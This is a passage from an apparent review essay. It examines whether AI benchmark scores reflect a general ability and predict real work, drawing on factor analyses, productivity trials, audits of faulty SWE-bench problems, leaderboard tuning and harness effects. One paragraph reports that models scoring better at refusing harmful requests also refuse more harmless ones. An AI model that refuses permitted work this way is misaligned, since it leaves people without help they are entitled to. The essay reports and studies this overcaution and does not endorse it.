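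- GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks in pairs and turns the preferences into a rating.
- Terminal-Bench v2.1 sets tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer.
- τ²-Bench tests whether a model can use software tools while talking to a simulated customer.
- τ³-Banking sets multi-step banking tasks that must follow a bank's policies.

The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

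In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. All the correlations were positive, with an average of .79. Zhu chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a dimension only if it explains more variance than the matching dimension in a same-sized table of random numbers. The variance a dimension explains is its eigenvalue, scaled so that each of the twelve benchmarks contributes 1 to the total. The first dimension had an eigenvalue of 9.53, against 1.79 for random data, and the second had 0.91, against 1.57. Parallel analysis therefore kept one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

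Zhu also extracted three factors, although the rule did not support this. The first explained 74.5 percent of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 percent. The drop of 14.9 points was just below the 15-point threshold set in the plan, but its 95 percent interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the estimate is very imprecise. All four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one of the three adjusted factors. A test of general knowledge also loaded on it, and more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks, so the evidence for calling this an economic factor is weak.

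In the out-of-sample test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, using either a single index (the average of those eleven) or three factors. To prevent leakage, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the models whose scores they would predict. The table gives the best result for each set of predictors, averaged over the four economic benchmarks, with the typical error in standard deviations.

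| Predictors | Typical error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | .741 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | .474 | 77% |
| Three factors | .433 | 81% |
| Three factors, release date, size and other details | .438 | 80% |

The three factors reduced the average squared error by .037, with a 95 percent interval of .019 to .055. The improvement was clear on three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. These results use ridge regression, a linear method that suits overlapping predictors. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted less accurately than the average. The plan did not specify which method to use, but the tree methods predicted the economic benchmarks less accurately than ridge regression did.

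The tests disagree partly because the structural one was very hard for a second factor to pass. The first dimension accounted for 9.53 of the total of 12, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven. A second factor would have needed more than 1.57, almost two thirds of the remainder. A dimension much weaker than that can still make predictions slightly more accurate. Zhu adds that 96 configurations are few for estimating structure but enough to detect a small improvement in prediction.

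The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by an average of .048, which is more than they improved predictions of the economic ones. So the leaderboard probably contains more than one dimension, but this result doesn't show that any of them is specific to economic work. Zhu did not hide all four economic benchmarks at once, so the study doesn't show how well the academic benchmarks alone predict them.

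Zhu calls the out-of-sample result predictive validity, but the criterion is another benchmark on the same leaderboard. This is like predicting people's arithmetic scores from their vocabulary scores, rather than predicting their job performance. The 77 percent figure measures how closely benchmarks agree with one another, and it would be just as high if none of them were related to paid work.

### Benchmarks that do not rise together

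Safety benchmarks fit the pattern much less well. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept that each benchmark's developers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48. They then tested whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts.

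For capability benchmarks, how well two rankings of models agreed depended little on whether the benchmarks tested the same concept. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Summarization was the only exception. One ability score per model also predicted answers to individual questions on a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark nearly as well as separate scores did.

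Safety benchmarks for the same concept often had near-zero or negative correlations with each other. Models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse at answering harmless ones, because they refused more of both. Privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks correlated negatively with capability. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove a benchmark is badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

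How strongly two benchmarks correlated often depended more on their scoring method than on the concept they tested. When the team predicted these correlations, sharing a format had a weight of .275 and sharing a concept had a weight of .138. Correlations were especially strong among benchmarks that use another AI model to grade free-text answers.

Correlations can also show that a benchmark measures something other than what its label suggests. In one example from BBQ, a bias benchmark, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ had a higher correlation with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference of .15.

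The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. But the team did not remove the general dimension before comparing concepts, so differences between strong and weak models could hide a real distinction between reasoning and knowledge. The study therefore shows that current scores do not separate the two, but it does not show that they are the same ability.

### Is the general factor only model size?

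Kearns argues that earlier researchers mistook an AI model's size for its ability, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" to separate the two. In this structure, parameter count influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the benchmark scores, with some error specific to each benchmark. Kearns fitted it to the scores of 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles ranging from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm.

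The average correlation between tasks was .64, and it fell to .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count predicts. Model size therefore explains only part of the correlation. The rest may still partly reflect scale, because parameter count doesn't include how much data and computation went into training.

In Kearns's thesis, an ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72 percent of the shared variance. The structured model added parameter count and transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped relation between size and performance, and its two largest factors had 41 and 36 percent. The transformation alone gave 41 and 37 percent, so the comparison does not support Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the Artificial Analysis data, the first factor's share rose from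 74.5 to 91.8 percent. The share evidently depends too much on the data and the method to show by itself whether a general ability exists.

Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time, fitting each method to the lowest 80 percent of that task's scores, and predicting the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components like those of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for parameter count alone. The structured model did better than the components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = .64). About 70 percent of its average advantage over the components came from a single task, on working out when someone was free to do something. Scores on other tasks predicted much better than model size did in this comparison.

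### Why a general factor may mean something different in models

Developers can train models of different sizes on the same data with the same methods, but no comparable experiment is possible with people. Ho and colleagues compared such models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. On average, a tenfold increase in computation went with an increase of about 0.4 units of ability. Although each generation had only four models, this is strong evidence that scale raises scores across many benchmarks at once. The developer's spending on computation is therefore a common cause of the correlations, which Spearman hoped to find for people, but it does not necessarily correspond to a single ability inside the model.

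Release date has a similar effect. Suppose a model's generation accounts for three quarters of the variance on every benchmark, and the rest is unrelated across benchmarks. Any two benchmarks would then correlate .75 across all models but zero among models of the same generation. The real effect is smaller, since a large first factor remained after Zhu adjusted for date. But a buyer usually chooses among current models, and a correlation across several years of releases overstates how well one benchmark predicts another among those models.

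Models are also less independent of one another than people in a study usually are. Many are modified versions of the same original, and competing developers use much of the same internet text and similar training methods. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591, mainly to remove near-duplicates. Shared training data can also contain benchmark questions and their answers, which may make scores on several benchmarks rise together. Developers may release only the models that do well in their own tests, so published models may not be a random sample of all the models trained.

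The samples of AI models are already small, and they are less informative when some of the models are related. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models from 31 families, and they accounted for this by resampling whole families when calculating margins of error. If the 53 models provided only as much information as 31 independent ones, an observed correlation of .70 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from .46 to .84. By comparison, Deary and colleagues had a sample of more than 70,000 children.

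## Do benchmark scores predict how AI systems perform in real work?

The Employment Service validated its test battery by comparing the scores of tens of thousands of workers with ratings of their work. There is very little comparable evidence for AI benchmarks. Most available studies either correlate one benchmark with another or test a few models in the field, and neither kind gives a validity coefficient for real work.

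### What a validation study would need

A validation study of a benchmark would use AI models instead of workers. Researchers would need benchmark scores for many models and a record of how well each model did the same real work, such as resolving a firm's customer complaints. If the work differed, a weak model with an easy job could look better than a strong model with a hard one.

The researchers should also fix the scores, including which benchmarks they use and how they weight them, before they see how the models did at work. If they try 40 benchmarks on 20 models, and the benchmarks are unrelated to the work and to one another, about two of the 40 will still correlate with the outcome beyond ±.44 by chance, which is enough for statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

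The outcome measure must also be reliable, because random error in grading the work lowers the correlation, just as random error in supervisors' ratings does. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Of these papers, 26 had no measure of agreement between graders that corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share could be lower in the field as a whole.

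One comparison of the right kind comes from robotics. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) tested robot control programs in a simulator and then in the real world, and found that the two sets of results correlated. None of the language-model studies described below meets all of these conditions.

The hardest condition to satisfy is having enough models. The table shows how imprecise an observed correlation of .50 is with different numbers of independent models.

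| Independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of .50 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −.68 to .96 |
| 10 | −.19 to .86 |
| 20 | .07 to .77 |
| 50 | .26 to .68 |
| 100 | .34 to .63 |

With 20 models, the true validity could be anywhere from close to zero to higher than anything psychologists have claimed for ability tests. The real range would be even wider, because models from a handful of developers are not independent.

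Range restriction makes the problem worse for anyone choosing among the best models. Suppose a benchmark correlates .90 with performance at work across all models, so that it accounts for 81 percent of the variance in performance and other factors account for 19 percent. Suppose also that scores among frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have a quarter of the spread. If the relation is linear and the errors stay the same size, the variance that the benchmark accounts for falls to a sixteenth of .81, or about .05, while the other .19 remains. Among frontier models, the benchmark therefore accounts for .05 / .24, or 21 percent, of the variance in performance, which corresponds to a correlation of .46.

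A study of ten frontier models that found exactly this correlation would have a 95 percent confidence interval from −.24 to .84. So even if a benchmark is an excellent guide to the difference between old and new models, a study of current models could fail to show that it predicts anything.

### Predicting one test from another

Data on real work outcomes are scarce, so researchers often use a second benchmark as the criterion. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* does this for AutumnBench, which tests how well models learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment by interacting with it. Across models, AutumnBench scores had a rank correlation of .89 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The correlation with scores on a mathematics competition was only .26. The paper describes the first result as consistent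 with the ability transferring to real software engineering. But SWE-bench Verified is also a benchmark, graded by automated tests, so whether its scores predict performance in real engineering needs checking too.

*CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark built from simulated worlds with several interacting agents, compares models' scores with their real-world forecasting scores, a criterion closer to practical use. The two correlated positively in every set of forecasts examined. The researchers fixed the weights in the overall benchmark score before testing the last four models, which meets one of the conditions above. They chose those four partly because forecasting scores for them already existed, so the models may not be typical.

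Benchmark scores do not always match user preferences. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, with rankings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily rank higher with voters. The mismatch could come from a flaw in the puzzles or in the votes, since people may vote for an answer because of its style.

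In the most careful study of this kind, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models from six families on four well-known common-sense benchmarks, including WinoGrande. They also gave the models eight tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a character in a story wrongly believes.

Gevers and Daelemans tested whether the benchmarks improved a forecast based on model size and three benchmarks that do not test common sense. Psychologists call this kind of improvement incremental validity. Because related models are similar, they fitted their formula to five model families and predicted the results of the sixth, repeating this for each family.

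The benchmarks clearly improved the forecast for only two of the eight tasks, the one on false beliefs and one on whether events in a story are physically possible. They helped to some extent with a third task, on what a sentence takes for granted. For three more, whether they helped depended on how the researchers scored the task. The remaining two, on sarcasm and on what a speaker feels, stayed hard to predict. A social reasoning benchmark generally predicted social tasks no better than a physical reasoning benchmark did. This agrees with Desai and colleagues' finding that capability benchmarks rank models in much the same way regardless of their labels.

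They also checked improved versions of the four benchmarks, two that leave out faulty questions and two that reword the questions. Three of the four ranked the models much as the originals did, and none made the forecasts substantially better.

Some of the failures may be due to the outcome measure. The task about speakers' feelings had only 31 questions. With so few, the score of a model whose true accuracy is 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so no predictor could do very well. The models were also fairly small, at 1 to 72 billion parameters, and came from families such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 that frontier models overtook long ago. The study is good evidence that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it will predict, but its outcome measures are still short text tasks with fixed answers.

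Many customer service benchmarks use a second AI model to play the customer. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared such models with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using the retail tasks from an earlier version of τ²-Bench. Success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents scored higher with simulated customers than with real people on moderately difficult tasks, and lower on the hardest ones. An error of this size could reverse the order of two frontier models that are only a few points apart.

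### Giving people different models

An experiment can test more directly whether better models lead to better work by randomly assigning workers models of different strength. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each had a professional task, such as revising a client report or analysing trial results, that took about 26 minutes on average. Participants were given one of 13 language models or placed in a control group without AI, and experts graded their work on a seven-point scale.

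Merali predicted the results from the amount of computation used to train each model rather than from its benchmark scores. This is a reasonable substitute because models trained with ten times as much computation tend to score higher on many benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues found for Llama models.

The clearest finding is about the quality of answers on tasks that needed only analysis and writing. Merali had experts grade answers from the models alone and from people working with the models.

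| Who did the work | Average grade with weaker models | Average grade with the strongest models | Change per tenfold increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5.0 to 6.0 | +0.51 |
| Person with model | about 4.3 | about 4.3 | −0.03 |

People without AI averaged 3.52. People with AI improved on the answers of weak models, but with the strongest models they handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone. The two rates of change in the last column differ by 0.54 points (95 percent interval roughly 0.1 to 1.0), so the difference is probably not due to chance.

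For models working alone, the relation corresponds to a correlation of about .30 between the logarithm of training computation and the grade of a single answer. The correlation would be higher with a model's average grade over many answers, because much of the variation between single answers would cancel out. For people working with a model, the correlation was about zero. Training computation therefore predicts the grades of a model's own answers but not those of people working with it, so a firm relying on this predictor would have to know whether it plans to use the model's answers directly or give the model to its staff.

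The evidence on speed is weaker than it first appears. Merali reports that task time fell by 8 percent for each year of progress in models (*p* ≈ .04). But that calculation includes the people without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Even if every model saved the same amount of time, the calculation would show a downward trend, because the people without AI would take longer and are assigned the earliest date.

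Among people who had a model, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a 6 percent reduction in time, but the 95 percent interval runs from a 16 percent reduction to a 6 percent increase. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats each person as a separate observation even though there were only 13 models. Merali's estimate that 56 percent of the gain came from computation and 44 percent from better methods depends on this figure and is no more certain.

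An earlier experiment gave more positive results. Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators do short translations with one of 13 models, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or with none. A tenfold increase in computation reduced the time taken by 12.3 percent and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The time fell by 21.1 percent for slower translators and 4.9 percent for faster ones. The two experiments don't conflict on speed, since 12.3 percent is within the later study's interval, but they seem to differ on quality. Perhaps this is because consultants feel obliged to rewrite a good draft that translators could keep.

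Both experiments used chat interfaces, without most of the tools that agents now have. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a pilot with newer models in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

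This suggests that newer models can still make a large difference to skilled people, contrary to what the flat grades in Merali's experiment might imply. But METR describes the work as an unpolished note, and it covers only one task. It also compares only two models, so any measure on which they differ will correlate at either 1 or −1 with the outcome. METR would need to repeat the experiment with a dozen models to show how well benchmark scores predict the size of the speed-up.

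### High scores and disappointing results in the field

Several well-known studies report that a model with a high benchmark score did poorly in practice. A validity coefficient measures how closely scores track outcomes across many models, so one model's result can't show that benchmarks fail to predict real work, though these studies are often cited as evidence of that. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 percent on a benchmark, and people who use them work 20 percent slower, 10 percent slower and at their usual speed, respectively. The benchmark correlates perfectly with the outcome, even though none of the models makes anyone faster. These studies can show whether a high score means what buyers assume it means.

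The best-known example is METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between February and June 2025, when the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with an interval of 2 to 39 percent (METR 2026). The best models of that time could solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. The result surprised METR's own researchers, but the benchmark measures how often a model solves a problem alone, while the trial measured how much time AI saves someone who already knows the code well.

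METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, newer tools and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero.

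By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. The tasks and people with the most to gain from AI were therefore missing, so METR thinks the true benefit is likely larger than its estimate.

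The change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster is in the direction rising benchmark scores would suggest. But the tools, the pay and the selection of tasks changed along with the models, so it's unclear how much of the change the scores predicted.

METR (2026) also examined SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's grader accepts a model's change to the code, called a patch, if the software then passes a set of tests. In a real project, a maintainer has to approve the change. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five models and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

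They approved only 68 percent of those human patches, which shows how unreliable a single maintainer's decision is. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a 34 percent approval rate becomes 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to accept. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the software, and others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions.

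METR reports how many patches from each model passed the tests on the 95 sampled problems. The shares in the table are calculated from those numbers.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Share of 95 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 66% |

The last three models are within 3 points of one another, less than the standard error of each score (about 5 points). Yet the maintainers saw clear differences between them. METR found that GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Claude models, and that the main improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. This is an example of range restriction. The benchmark separates Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the rest, but the top three scores are too close together to predict much about which of those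 models a maintainer would prefer.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would get comments and revise the patch, and that better instructions might fix many of the style problems. Approval rates may have been rising more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. When METR included only the models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, which could easily be chance. None of the five models is newer than Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may differ for current models.

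In an Oxford-led trial, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when working alone from the full descriptions. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than a control group using their usual sources. As in Merali's experiment, the models' own performance poorly predicted what people achieved with them. People often left out important details or did not pick the right answer from the model's suggestions.

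A laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical biology. It used models from mid-2025, which already did well on written biology tests. Among the 153 participants, 5.2 percent of those with access to AI (four people) completed the main series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet (five people). A difference of one person can't show that AI was useless, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. Still, most beginners did not become competent laboratory workers within the trial's eight weeks, even with access to models that scored well on written tests. Later models might give a different result.

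### Do realistic work tests rank models differently?

Tests built from real paid work come closer to measuring what buyers care about. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, consists of tasks that professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own work. Other professionals compare a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

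GDPval ranks models much as general benchmarks do. In Zhu's July 2026 data, which used Artificial Analysis's version of the test, GDPval belonged to the same single factor as the academic benchmarks. This could mean general benchmarks predict professional work well. It could also mean GDPval is still quite like a benchmark, since each task comes with complete instructions and the model has no colleagues, clients or earlier mistakes to deal with.

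The Remote Labor Index, from October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had been paid to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and games. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the result. Manus, the best of the six agents at launch, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects (six), and the weakest on 0.8 percent (two). Differences that small can't establish a ranking, so the first results could not show whether general benchmarks predicted success on the index. A criterion that nearly every model fails leaves little variation to predict, as does a benchmark that nearly every model passes.

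Newer models also fall short when the standard is high enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its own capabilities index. The highest general scores available therefore did not guarantee acceptable work at this one employer. The index could still rank the models correctly, because they may have differed in how close they came to the standard.

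Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. But their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring the training of models, 35 percent for starting it, and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. A single index, which gives an agent the same score for all three, might predict which of two agents will be better at each job, but a manager deciding which jobs to hand over would need separate records for each one. These figures are also OpenAI's estimates of its own products, and no outside group has checked them.

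### Revenue, code and other series that rise together

Some researchers test the validity of benchmarks against economy-wide data. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared AI revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is useful evidence because customers are unlikely to keep paying for models that do nothing for them.

But two series that both rise over time will correlate strongly even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two series each rise by one unit a quarter for twelve quarters, with independent random fluctuations around that trend that have a standard deviation of 1. The steady rise gives each series a variance of about 11.9, and the fluctuations add 1, so the correlation will be around 11.9 / 12.9, or .92. Any other quantity that grew over the same three years, such as the number of data centres or the price of memory chips, could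 take the place of either series.

The twelve quarters are not independent cases either, because each quarter's revenue is mostly the previous quarter's revenue plus some growth. Revenue also depends on prices, how many firms have heard of the product, and whether the developer has enough computers to serve them, all of which have changed as models improved.

A more informative analysis would remove the common trend. If the index measures something customers value, revenue should grow faster than usual after quarters in which the index rises faster than usual. Researchers could also compare models released at about the same time to see whether customers move to the ones with higher scores. OpenAI's figures from March to October have the same weakness as the revenue data, because success on research tasks doubled while general scores were also rising. With only two points in time, researchers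 can't separate the effect of better models from that of better tools or more practised users.

Studies of software firms show that AI's measured effect depends heavily on the outcome chosen. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not increase to match. A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a similar pattern in data from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after firms adopted AI agents for programming, lines of code rose by 30 percent and proposed changes by 23 percent, but the rate at which teams completed their planned tasks and features did not change significantly.

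The time people spent reviewing code accounts for at least part of the difference. The average time between proposing a change and adding it to the product rose by 49 percent, and reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often. This fits METR's finding that many patches pass the tests but are not good enough for a maintainer to accept.

Neither study compares different models, so neither gives a validity coefficient for any benchmark. They do suggest that a coding benchmark would probably predict how much code a firm writes better than how many products or features it finishes.

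## Why do benchmark forecasts fail, and would a theory of the capability help?

A benchmark forecast fails when something raises or lowers a model's score without equally affecting its work. The best-documented causes are faulty grading, questions the model saw in training, tuning to a public leaderboard, and the software that connects the model to the test. Forecasts also fail when people interpret a model's score on an exam written for humans as they would a person's.

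### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified shows how faulty grading and remembered answers can combine. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by screening out faulty problems from an older one. The model gets only a short description of a bug and cannot see the tests its repair must pass. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

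OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent were faulty. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description left out. To pass one of these, a model has to name a new function `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

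These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. About 82 problems are faulty, or 16 percent of all 500. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

The faulty problems can affect the ranking because a model can pass them if it has memorized the original fix. If no model could solve them, they would lower every score by the same amount. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it referred in its written reasoning to the software's release notes, which mention a parameter that the tests require but the problem description omits. Memorization may not explain all 31, but they account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six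 months.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models at length about each problem to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini needed only a problem's identification number. This is strong evidence that all three had seen part of the benchmark in training, but it doesn't show how many problems each model remembered or how much that raised its score. Remembered problems distort a forecast most when some models remember more than others, just as coaching does when some people taking a test get more of it than others.

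OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken, and human engineers confirmed 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

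The best score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The best model passed about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 as sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these passes probably came from weak tests that accept an incomplete fix. Others may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' change histories.

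### Tuning to a public leaderboard

Developers who can submit many versions and see each score may choose the one that happens to suit the public questions. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares public and hidden scores in a contest for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment. All teams used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track they could change the model's instructions, and in the execution track they could change the program that carried out a fixed plan.

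The public leaderboard used 11 scenarios. After the deadline, the organisers ran each team's best public submission on 11 hidden scenarios involving unfamiliar types of equipment. Although 149 teams registered, far fewer produced a score.

| Track | Teams | Average public score | Average hidden score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | .69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.6 | 53.2 | −.13 |

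In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) report a 95 percent interval from −.64 to .45 for the −.13 and call the result only suggestive, so it does not mean that the best public teams did worst on the hidden scenarios.

It is also weak evidence of tuning. With 11 scenarios, the score of a team that would solve half of all such scenarios has a standard error of 15 percentage points. The public leader in the execution track fell from 72.7 to 45.5 percent, a difference of three scenarios. The 13 teams all used the same model and had only five different public scores, so there was little real variation to predict. Tuning should also have made the average hidden score much lower than the average public score, but in this track it was only 1.4 points lower.

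The planning track fits the tuning explanation better, because its average score fell by 11.3 points. Choosing the best of several attempts could produce a drop that large without deliberate cheating. Suppose a team submits seven versions, roughly the average in this contest, and each would solve half of all possible scenarios. If chance alone decides which public scenarios each version solves, the best of the seven will solve an average of 7.7 of the 11 public scenarios, or 70 percent. The same version will solve about 50 percent of the hidden ones. However, the unfamiliar equipment may simply have been harder, and the results fit either explanation.

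A case from Meta involves more deliberate selection. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for its Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. A customer using one of those models could not expect it to match all the reported results.

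### The software around the model

Most agent benchmarks run a model through a harness, a program that gives it information, carries out its actions and controls how much of the history it can see. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions, scored by comparing a model's moves with people's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

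| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. At maximum effort, changing the harness shifted the score by 36 points. Across effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness but varied by only about 3 points with the Provider Adapter. The benchmark's ability to distinguish between effort settings, and perhaps between models, therefore depends on the harness.

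An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent after OpenAI turned on settings that retained its reasoning and condensed its history. Without these settings, the model had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI has an interest in favourable scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its point.

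Both harnesses are useful, but for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare developers' models under the same minimal conditions. A firm that uses OpenAI's software with both features switched on would learn more from the Provider Adapter score, while a firm whose own software discards the model's reasoning would learn more from the Standard score. It is a mistake, however, to compare models using scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent.

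### Why a human examination score does not transfer

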